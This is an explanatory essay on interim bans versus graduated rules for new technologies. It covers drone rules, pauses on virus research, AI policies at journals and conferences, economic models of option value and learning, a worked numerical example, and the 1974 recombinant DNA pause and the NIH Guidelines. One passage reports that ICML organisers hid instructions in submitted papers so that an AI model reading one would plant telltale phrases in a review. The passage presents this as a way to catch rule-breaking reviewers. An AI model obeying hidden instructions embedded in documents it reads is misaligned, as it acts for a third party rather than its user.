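# Temporary bans and graduated rules: how institutions have responded to new technology

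## What are interim bans and graduated rules, and how can they be compared?

An interim ban, also called a moratorium or a pause, prohibits a technology, or one use of it, under a rule that an institution announces as temporary while it decides what to do. Graduated rules allow some uses at once and attach stricter conditions to riskier ones, up to prohibition. Governments, research funders, journals and schools have tried both on technologies that arrived before anyone knew their risks. The choice has come up again in proposals to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

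Regulators have responded to drones with both an interim ban and graduated rules. In June 2014 the US National Park Service ordered every national park to close its land and water to drones. Drones would affect parks "in ways that have yet to be identified", according to its *Policy Memorandum 14-05* (2014), and the agency announced that the ban would stay until it had written a regulation for the whole park system. European regulators instead sorted drone flights into three categories by risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), "open" flights skip the standard aviation procedures, "specific" flights need a risk assessment, and "certified" flights generally need a certified operator and aircraft and a licensed pilot. Each category is a tier, meaning one level in a set of graduated rules.

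### Four features of design

Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argued against a moratorium on changing human DNA that children inherit in *Germline genome editing*, but both sides can use their checklist. They wrote that anyone proposing a moratorium has to settle what it forbids, how long it lasts, what exceptions it allows and whether it would have any real effect. Graduated rules raise the same questions, which correspond to four features on which real cases vary: scope, exit condition, exemptions and enforcement.

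Scope is the set of uses that a rule covers. The Park Service ban covered every kind of drone, whether for recreation or business, but only banned launching, landing or operating one from park land or water, so someone outside the boundary could still fly a drone over the park. The US government's 2014 pause on risky virus research covered a much narrower subject. As Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it withheld funding from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, while other virology continued.

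The exit condition is the date, finding or decision that ends an interim ban or moves a use to another tier. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop one type of experiment for 60 days, which is an exit by date, though they extended the pause and it ran for a year. The 2014 funding pause had an exit by event, since it was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Kaan and colleagues hold that a moratorium must have one or the other, and that an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction. By that test, the Park Service ban is a borderline case. Whatever the agency announced, the memorandum keeps the ban in force until the director supersedes or rescinds it, and commits the agency only to "consider" a permanent regulation, so the agency could comply fully and still keep the ban indefinitely.

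Under graduated rules, the exit condition is the evidence that moves a use up or down a tier. That evidence can be a safety record. The European Commission admitted low-risk flights by one simple class of aircraft, popular with model flyers, to the "open" category partly because the class had a good safety record.

An exemption is permission for a named person or project to do what a ban forbids. During the 2014 funding pause, the head of a funding agency could let a project proceed if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". As Epstein points out, the word "urgently" excluded projects that were necessary but could wait for the new policy.

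Enforcement covers how an institution finds violations and what it does about them. The 2012 pause relied on researchers to keep their word. The 2014 pause applied only through government funding, so it did not bind laboratories that received none. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) forbade some of its peer reviewers to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and went further to enforce the rule. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, so that a model reading one would insert telltale phrases in the review. They then rejected papers that the offending reviewers had submitted to the conference.

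### Where the two responses overlap

Few real cases are purely bans or purely graduated rules. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits on a spectrum between activities that need no permission and activities for which none is available. A general permit allows a whole class of activity unless the regulator withdraws approval, while a specific permit lifts a default prohibition for one applicant at a time. Biber and Ruhl point out that the most permissive permits look much like having no permit requirement, and the most restrictive look much like a ban.

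An interim ban with many exemptions is therefore a licensing system in practice, and the Park Service ban moved toward one. After a surge in requests to fly, the agency's acting director transferred the power of approval from headquarters to the regions (Reynolds, 2017, *Reassignment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Approval Authority to the Regional Directors*). The National Park Service's *Reference Manual #60* (2024) lists ten types of mission, from search and rescue to scientific research, and the approval each one needs. The same closure order works as a licensing system for biologists and film crews but as a ban for hobbyists, because the manual rules out permits for recreational flying except at designated airstrips for model aircraft.

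If nobody can meet the conditions of the top tier in a set of graduated rules, that tier is in effect a ban. Many sets of graduated rules also contain explicit bans. ICML's "permissive" policy in 2026 let reviewers use language models to understand a paper or polish their own prose, but forbade them to ask a model to judge the paper. Its "conservative" policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, but excused inadvertent use through search engines and spelling checkers.

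The mildest condition is a disclosure rule, which allows a use if the user declares it. Academic journals have mostly adopted this rule for AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals. They found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 strictly banned authors' use of AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. They could not identify a policy for the remaining 1,529.

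The two responses still differ in whether people can go ahead before the institution acts. An interim ban makes everyone wait until the institution grants an exemption or lifts the ban, while graduated rules let people in the lowest tier proceed unless the institution stops them. Biber and Ruhl note that the fixed costs of applying for a permit weigh most heavily on small applicants, so a ban with exemptions can favour large organisations even if its criteria are neutral.

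### Three outcomes and the evidence for them

*Learning* is knowledge of risks and benefits that people gained while the ban or rules applied, and that a later decision used or could have used. The best evidence is a study or incident record from that period that rule-makers relied on when they wrote the next rule. An increase in research papers is weaker evidence, since scientists might have written them without the ban or rules.

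Institutions tend to learn different things from bans and graduated rules. A ban gives an institution time to review what it already knows, but prevents it from gaining experience with the banned use. Graduated rules allow that experience, but only in the tiers that people can enter, and it is lost unless someone records it. How a ban or rule is designed can affect learning more than the choice between them. Biber and Ruhl explain that specific permits give a regulator information about the activity, the applicant and the likely harm, which it can pool across cases. General permits require less information. A regulator may therefore learn more from a ban with a steady flow of exemptions than from a lenient rule under which nobody files a report.

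*Compliance* is the share of people covered by a rule who follow it. This is distinct from the share who say they follow it and the share who aren't caught breaking it. At ICML, different measures gave very different results. The hidden instructions flagged about 1.5% of the reviews written under the 2026 ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers who reported being under the ban admitted to using a language model. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, software that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classed only 52% of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written.

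All three measures have faults. The hidden phrases catch only reviewers who give the paper file to a model and leave the planted words in the review. The survey relied on volunteers and left out people the conference had already caught. Pangram makes mistakes. But the hidden phrases almost never produce a false alarm, so 1.5% is close to the minimum violation rate, and anyone who had only that number would have called the ban a near-total success. Claims about compliance that rest on a single measure deserve some suspicion.

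*Later rules* are those that replaced the first response. They count as better if their authors used what people had learned and if the rules lasted. The evidence is mostly documentary: the text of the new rule, the reasons its authors gave, and the dates of any amendment or repeal. Survival alone is weak evidence of quality, because a poor rule can stay in force for years when nobody has time to rewrite it. An interim ban that becomes permanent without any new finding has lasted, but it does not count as better because it was not based on anything learned since the ban began.

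Harm prevented would be the most natural measure for comparing these policies. It is not used here because many of the accidents people feared are rare. A decade without a laboratory-made epidemic could mean that a ban worked or that the danger was small all along.

### The selection problem

Suppose a school bans AI after a run of cheating, while a neighbouring school that never had the problem does not. The first school may record more cheating the next year even if its ban reduced cheating. This is called the selection problem. Institutions that ban a technology differ from those that do not, so differences in their outcomes may not be due to the ban. Economists face the same problem when they compare US states. In *Unnatural Experiments?*, Besley and Case (2000) studied state benefits for injured workers and argued that if states choose policies in response to their own economic and political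 conditions, researchers must identify and control for those conditions before they can say what a policy did.

The ICML data allow a rare estimate of the size of the distortion. Reviewers could state which policy they preferred. Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written among those who asked for the ban and got it, and 29% among those who asked for permission and got it, a gap of 30 percentage points. The organisers also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random, and for them the figures were 48% under the ban and 35% under permission, a gap of 13 points. On these numbers, more than half of the 30-point gap came from differences between the reviewers who chose each rule. The exact split is uncertain (the 29% rests on only 100 reviews), but the direction is what Besley and Case would lead one to expect.

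Three kinds of comparison reduce the problem.

**Comparing one institution before and after** a ban or rule keeps its members and mission roughly the same, so they cannot explain a difference. Events around the same time still could. The US government paused funding for some virus research in 2014 in response to accidents in which federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and influenza samples. If laboratories grew more careful afterwards, the accidents alone might explain the change. AI is harder to compare this way because the technology itself also changes from year to year.

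Researchers can also compare two similar institutions that chose different rules. Both go through the same events, so timing is no longer a problem, but selection is, because the institutions may have differed in ways that affected their choice. If records exist from before and after the rule, researchers can compare the change in one institution with the change in the other, which cancels out any fixed difference between them. The dates and numbers needed for this are often missing. He and Bu did not have the dates on which journals adopted their AI policies, and the 27 journals with strict bans were too few to analyse separately. They could compare journals with and without an AI policy, but could not compare bans with disclosure rules.

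**Comparing two rules inside one institution** is the strongest guard against selection bias, especially when the rules are assigned at random. At ICML, the randomised group consisted of reviewers who had said they would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all permitted some AI use. The organisers put 1,008 of them under the ban and 912 under limited permission. But the experiment excluded reviewers with firm preferences, and both groups belonged to one conference with one set of organisers. The result can show how a policy changed reviews in 2026, but not which policy leads to better rules later.

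No single comparison covers all three outcomes, then, and it makes sense to take whatever each case offers. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, a framework for judging health policies from changes that happen in the ordinary course of events, likewise favours several methods over a narrow set of techniques. The cases differ a good deal in what they allow:

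| Case | Comparison available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering from 1974 | Before and after within one research field | The science moved while the rules did |
| Virus research from 2012 | Before and after within one government's funding | Accidents and new outbreaks in the same years |
| Temporary bans that come up for renewal | Before and after each renewal | Reasons for renewing may differ from reasons for banning |
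| Drones | Two institutions that chose differently | A parks agency and an aviation regulator have different duties |
| AI at journals and conferences | Two rules inside one institution (ICML); similar journals that chose differently | Very few journals with strict bans |
| AI in schools | Before and after within one school system; similar systems that chose differently | Students can use AI at home |
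| Sudden bans on tools in wide use | Before and after; users inside and outside the ban | Users can switch to another tool |
| Proposed pause on frontier AI | None yet | Only analogy with the other cases |

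## When does it make sense to ban first and learn later?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) set out the standard economic argument for waiting. Both papers are about natural land and other irreplaceable assets, but the same reasoning applies to a technology that would be hard to withdraw. It favours an interim ban under some conditions and graduated rules under others, and a small numerical example is enough to show which conditions matter.

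### The value of keeping a choice open

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. The income from crops is certain, but the forest's value is uncertain because it may or may not contain valuable genetic material. An owner who clears the forest now can't get it back, while one who waits to learn what it contains can still clear it or keep it. The gain in expected value from choosing later, with that knowledge, is the *quasi-option value* of waiting. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo and more information is expected.

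An owner who compares only clearing now with preserving forever leaves out quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, showed that this mistake always favours clearing too soon. In their model, quasi-option value is always positive, but a large enough gain from acting today can still outweigh it and make waiting the worse choice. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action without ruling it out.

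The original argument was about all-or-nothing choices. There is a more technical dispute about whether it also holds for choices of degree, such as how much of a technology to allow. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails if people are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later.

Permitting a new technology can be irreversible in two ways. First, knowledge may be impossible to take back. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. Second, use may be hard to stop. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after it became clear that the models harmed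 learning.

Acemoglu and Lensman built a model in which each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly, speed up as confidence grows, and start with the sectors where it could do the least harm. A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities.

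Acemoglu and Lensman make the most developed economic case for delay, but the policy they propose looks more like graduated rules than a general ban. They suggest that if a regulator cannot tax each sector separately, it may help to prohibit use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low. Their case also depends on the assumption, made "mostly for simplicity", that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology.

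### When knowledge comes from use

Fisher and Hanemann called this *independent learning*, and contrasted it with *dependent learning*, in which only the irreversible activity produces the information. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of wild plants while the land stays wild. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions involved independent learning, but agreed that dependent learning strengthens the case for allowing some development.

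Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the same argument for AI. In this model, a planner decides how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of full adoption, so half of full adoption gives a 50% chance. When the planner can reverse adoption, rapid adoption may be right even if AI looks likely to do more harm than good on average, because the planner can stop after one bad period, while a good period leads to many more. When adoption is irreversible, this argument weakens and may fail. Gans attributed the disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to their assumption about learning, which Gans called "lab learning".

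Learning by use also has a danger, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can easily change a technology but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time they discover the bad effects, the economy and everyday life often depend on the technology so heavily that controlling it is "extremely difficult" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). This is called the *Collingridge dilemma*. In his example, a government in 1908 could still have altered the car's design and use quite cheaply, but had no way to predict the air pollution.

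An interim ban takes advantage of the early period, when a new technology is easy to control. Graduated rules are meant to let institutions learn from the technology's use while that use is still small enough to control.

The dilemma is less severe for some technologies than for others. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that governments had often escaped it. One reason is that a new technology can have familiar risks. A new factory process may emit a pollutant whose effects chemists already understand, so a regulator can predict the harm before it happens. Parson judged the hardest risks to be those with a newly discovered cause, those that depend on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and those of broad, loosely defined capabilities. These distinctions help show what an institution can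 learn during a ban. Toxicologists can test a chemical that nobody sells, but it is much harder to study how students will use a chatbot in a school that bans it.

### Why a ban is cheap to write and apply

An institution facing a new technology may also choose a ban simply because it takes less work. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work that two kinds of law require. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 60, specifies what is allowed before people act. A *standard*, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards whether someone complied. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because people must guess how an official will decide and officials must consider each case. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same conduct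 comes up often.

Kaplow also separated this choice from the choice between simple and complex laws, and that distinction explains the appeal of a flat ban. A ban is a rule, so it is easy to apply, since a park ranger only needs to see whether somebody is flying a drone. The ban is also so simple that writing it doesn't take the usual work of deciding which drones are dangerous, at what height and near which animals.

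A temporary ban blocks harmless uses along with harmful ones. Graduated rules avoid some of that loss but take more work. Institutions can draw the lines between tiers in advance, which requires knowledge they may not have yet, or they can require a case-by-case risk assessment, as European regulators do for "specific" drone flights, which adds work to every application. The case for a ban is therefore strongest in the first weeks or months. As knowledge accumulates, the lines become easier to draw, and the ban blocks more and more harmless uses the longer it lasts.

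### A worked example

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability 0.2, and an institution must decide whether to allow it in each of two equally weighted periods. Full use for one period gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 60 if it is harmful. The institution can stop use after the first period but cannot undo harm already done. Full use has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 per period, so an institution that will never learn more about the technology should not allow it.

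Under an interim ban, the first period is worth 0. Let qB be the probability that the institution learns during the ban whether the technology is safe or harmful. If it learns this, it allows full use when the technology is safe and refuses when it is harmful, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If it doesn't, it keeps refusing, which is worth 0. The ban is therefore worth 8qB. All of this is quasi-option value, because the ban would be worth nothing without the chance to learn.

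Under graduated rules, the institution allows one fifth of full use in the first period. The average loss is then 0.8, a fifth of the 4 expected under full use. If qG is the probability of learning the truth this way, graduated rules are worth −0.8 + 8qG. They beat a ban only if qG exceeds qB, the probability of learning the truth during a ban, by more than 0.1. If laboratory studies during a ban have a 50% chance of settling the question, graduated rules have to raise that chance above 60%.

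Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Value of the ban | Value of the tier | When the tier wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8qB | −0.8 + 8qG | qG exceeds qB by more than 0.1 |
| Any use at all can cause the whole loss | 8qB | −10.4 + 8qG | Never |
| A fifth of full use continues in breach of the ban and teaches nothing | −0.8 + 8qB | −0.8 + 8qG | qG exceeds qB |

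The example leaves out administrative costs. If the tier costs 0.8 more to run than the ban, it needs twice the advantage in learning, 0.2 instead of 0.1.

### Three questions for a real case

The base case assumes that harm scales with use, so a fifth of the use does a fifth of the damage. That is a fair approximation for drones that might fall on visitors, but a poor one for an engineered virus, because one escape from one laboratory could start an epidemic. If any use can cause the whole loss, the tier gains only 2 when the technology is safe but still loses 60 when it is harmful, so its first period is worth −10.4. Learning for certain afterwards whether the technology is safe adds only 8, which brings the total to −2.4 at most. A ban that people obey is never worth less than zero, so it is the better choice even if nobody learns anything while it lasts.

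Many technologies lie between these extremes. If a tier raises the chance of finding out the truth by 50 percentage points, which is a lot, it is worth having as long as its small amount of use risks less than about 47% of the full loss. A very informative tier can therefore be worth having even if the harm it risks is far out of proportion to the amount of use. But an institution that cannot cap the damage from small-scale use has a strong reason to ban.

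**Does learning need use?** If laboratory work, simulation or the experience of other countries can answer the institution's question about the technology, qB may be as high as qG, in which case the tier adds risk without improving the chance of finding out. If only use can answer it, qB is close to zero, and a little over a one-in-ten chance of finding out is enough to justify the tier.

Two models of dependent learning give opposite advice about how much use to allow. The economist A. Myrick Freeman, to whom Fisher and Hanemann were replying, assumed that any development, however small, reveals the whole truth. On that assumption, the institution in the example should make the tier as small as it can and collect nearly the full 8. In Gans's model, a fifth of full use has only a one-in-five chance of exposing harm. If the first period passes without visible harm, the probability that the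 technology is harmful falls only from 20% to about 17%. Full use breaks even at about 14%, so the institution would still refuse it and would have lost 0.8 on the tier with no benefit. The tier would have to allow a third of full use before a first period without visible harm could justify expanding it. Full use in the first period would be worth −4 + 8 = 4, which is better than any ban with less than an even chance of finding the truth.

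A small tier can be the best option or a waste, depending on how much the institution learns from each use. Rule-makers can help it learn more by requiring reports.

The base case assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If a fifth of full use continues secretly, the ban has the same expected cost as the tier, and the tier is better if it improves learning even slightly. That much secret use is plausible. In an anonymous survey at the machine-learning conference ICML, 22.5% of reviewers who reported being under the ban admitted to using a language model, though this is a share of reviewers, not of use. Secret users also have good reason not to report what went wrong.

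The comparison assumes that people stay inside the tier, which may also be wrong. Someone who would ignore a ban might also ignore the conditions of a permit. The choice depends on whether allowing some uses draws people away from the prohibited ones or helps them hide those uses.

### Objections

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the probabilities, and small differences in them can change the answer. If the chance of harm were 0.1 instead of 0.2, uninformed use would be worth +3 per period, and an institution that could learn nothing should allow the technology. Few experts could tell those two risks apart in the first year of a new technology. The OECD chapter argues that waiting may improve knowledge of the probabilities, so there is still a case for delay, but it leaves open how useful the method is when the probabilities are this uncertain.

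An institution also can't check its estimate just from how things turned out. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is good evidence that they had to use the technology to learn about it. The absence of harm is weaker evidence, because in the worked example uninformed use turns out well four times out of five and is still a bad bet.

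Koh and Sanguanmoo's own proposal deals with a different kind of ignorance, in which the regulator may know less than the firm it regulates. In their model, the firm also gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does, and both the firm and the regulator learn as the technology grows and as time passes. The policy that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises according to what it has learned. The firm may do as it likes below the cap. If a firm inclined to take risks still goes slower than the cap allows, its private information about the technology is probably unfavourable, and society gains from its caution.

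In this scheme, an interim ban is a cap at zero and a low tier is a cap slightly above zero, so the result does not settle which is better. It does favour a limit that changes with the evidence over a fixed one. Such a limit protects a regulator who doesn't know the firm's motives or what the firm privately knows, but the regulator still has to use judgement to choose a starting probability that the technology is harmful.

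Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for instance by developing vaccines or writing laws. If one period of delay cut the chance of harm from 0.2 to 0.1, the ban in the example would be worth 3 even if the institution learned nothing about the technology itself.

Another objection is that bans are politically hard to end. A ban is worth 8qB only if officials lift it as soon as they find that the technology is safe. They may hesitate, because an official who wrongly lifts a ban will be blamed, while people who would have benefited from the technology may never know what they missed. If officials lifted the ban only half the time when they should, it would be worth 4qB. A tier that taught them no more than the ban would then be better whenever the chance of learning was above 0.2, provided they were more willing to expand a permission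 than to end a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that, if the technology grows in a finite number of steps, their speed limit is the only worst-case-optimal policy that a regulator would never have reason to replace. But the regulator in their model cares only about society's welfare, so the proof does not apply to officials who fear blame.

Permission can be just as hard to withdraw. Parson describes how a technology used at scale attracts economic and political interests that resist controls. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are often delayed and spread across many, so a tier's users will usually be better organised than the people harmed. An institution can reduce the problem by granting permission for a fixed term, so that users have to argue for renewal.

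Suppose this fails, and the tier's fifth of full use must continue in the second period whatever the institution finds. The tier's value drops from −0.8 + 8qG to −1.6 + 6.4qG. If a ban would teach nothing, the tier now needs a more than 25% chance of revealing the truth to do better than the ban, up from 10%. If a ban would have an even chance of revealing the truth, the tier needs a more than 87.5% chance. Once the ban's chance reaches 60%, no tier of this size can do better, even if it is certain to reveal the truth.

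## What did the 1974 pause on genetic engineering achieve, and what did the rules after it do?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. When they put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign gene along with its own genes each time it divides.

In July 1974, a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause some genetic engineering experiments. A conference ended the pause in February 1975 and recommended graduated rules, which the US government turned into detailed guidelines in 1976. The field tried both a pause and graduated rules within two years, and many of the same people designed both.

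### An experiment that Paul Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wanted to copy the virus's DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz had already isolated a suitable carrier for the DNA and put it back into *E. coli*, so the experiment could soon be done.

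That June, Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, the instructor, telephoned Berg to object that the virus would be going into "a bug that grows in your gut". Donald Fredrickson recounts the call in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. Berg consulted other scientists and stopped because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

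Berg's decision affected only his own laboratory. In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, and other laboratories began asking for plasmids, the small loops of bacterial DNA that carry foreign genes. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the requests came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. One laboratory's caution could no longer prevent such experiments, so a pause would have to cover everyone who could obtain a plasmid.

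### What the 1974 letter asked scientists to defer

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the problem. Its eleven members included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two pioneers of the technique. In a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), under the title *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment voluntarily:

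- Type 1 experiments made new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that the strain did not already have. This type also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.
- Type 2 experiments joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell, such as a plasmid.

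The letter said that scientists should carefully weigh plans to put animal DNA into bacteria and not undertake such experiments "lightly", but it did not call for a halt to them. Other recombinant DNA research could continue.

The Berg letter set a vague condition for ending the pause. Scientists were to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". A temporary ban worded that way could last for years. But the letter also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave scientists a date by which they would have to discuss the pause again. It asked the NIH to set up a committee to run experiments on the hazards and write guidelines.

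### How the Asilomar conference ended the pause

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had learned little about the danger in the seven months since the letter. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. Scientists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival.

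Participants at the meeting realised that they could limit the danger in a new way, by breeding bacteria and plasmids too weak to live outside a laboratory. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot, an NIH official, called this idea, biological containment, a major advance. The pause gave scientists time to invent this safeguard, but they still did not know whether they needed it.

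The conference recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions matched to four levels of estimated risk. It kept a short list of experiments that nobody should attempt yet, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes.

These recommendations relaxed some restrictions and tightened others. Scientists could now put animal-virus DNA into bacteria, which the letter had asked them to defer, if they used weakened bacteria and a moderately secure laboratory. But the conference asked for the same precautions with DNA from any warm-blooded animal, and the weakened bacteria were still under development. A scientist who wanted to copy mouse genes therefore faced stricter rules after the pause than during it, when the only request had been to think carefully.

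### How the NIH Guidelines sorted experiments

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference. Its rules, the NIH Guidelines, took effect in June 1976. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise the conference, wrote in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) that the NIH meant to set precautions high at first and lower them only when there was substantial new information.

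The Guidelines defined four levels of physical containment:

- P1 required only the standard practices of an ordinary microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added restrictions on access, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air.
- P3 kept the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air would flow in and not out.
- P4 put the work behind airlocks and showers, in airtight cabinets that researchers reached into through built-in gloves.

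The rules also set three levels of biological containment, named after K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades. EK1 meant using ordinary K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut, and plasmids that seldom spread to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or plasmids until, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm an EK2 system's safety. The NIH director had to certify each EK2 and EK3 system before anyone could use it.

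Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed both kinds of containment, in case one failed. The required levels depended on where the foreign DNA came from and how much the researcher knew about it. Requirements were generally strictest for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and puts the unsorted pieces into bacteria. Some pieces might contain unknown harmful genes.

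| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in a human body. The Guidelines raised the containment level for plants and other sources that caused disease or made toxins. They lowered it for embryonic tissue from primates and cold-blooded vertebrates because this tissue was less likely to contain viruses.

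Researchers could move from each tier to a lower one by providing evidence about their own material. For example, a laboratory studying one chicken gene needed P3 and EK2 if it started from all the chicken's DNA. Once it had found the bacteria that carried the gene, studied that DNA rigorously and gathered enough evidence that it was harmless, it could continue at P2 and EK1. The laboratory could also purify the gene first. If the gene made up at least 99% of the sample and there was evidence that no harmful genes were present, the laboratory could lower one kind of containment by one step, to P2 and EK2 or to P3 and EK1.

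The Guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment:

- using DNA from the more dangerous human and animal pathogens, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment
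- giving microbes a drug resistance they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a drug less useful in medicine or farming
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products, though the committee could grant exemptions for work of direct benefit to society.

The rules permitted shotgun experiments with primate DNA but in effect banned them for most laboratories. Singer noted in January 1977 that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so these experiments were possible only in the few P4 laboratories. Even EK2 work depended on a single certified strain of bacteria with two plasmids, and on one certified virus.

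In the same year, British scientists produced a different system, which prohibited no experiments outright. As Fredrickson put it in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the Americans wrote an extensive code, while the British set minimum rules and let them develop case by case. The American tables gave researchers more certainty about what they could do, but the NIH would have to rewrite them whenever the science changed.

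### Learning about the danger

The Berg letter had asked for experiments on the hazards. The best known was by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH, who worked with polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in newborn rodents. It suited the test because it readily infects mice but does not appear to infect people. Their team put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. If gut bacteria could pass on a tumour virus, the mice should have become infected.

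The Guidelines made the test hard to carry out. Putting animal-virus DNA into *E. coli* required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. No EK3 systems existed, so the researchers needed a P4 laboratory. In spring 1977, Time described two new P4 facilities as "almost ready", one of them a sealed trailer on the NIH grounds. Opponents sued in May 1977 to block the experiment, and a court did not reject their request until March 1978.

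The team published its results in *Science* in 1979, nearly five years after the letter. Mice that received living bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Some forms of the joined DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected the DNA directly, though the virus itself was far more infectious.

Fredrickson was referring to this kind of delay when he wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". An experiment to test whether a hazard was real had to meet the same conditions as any other experiment that might create that hazard. He did not suggest a remedy in that passage, but an obvious one would have been to give risk experiments their own tier, with early access to the most secure laboratories.

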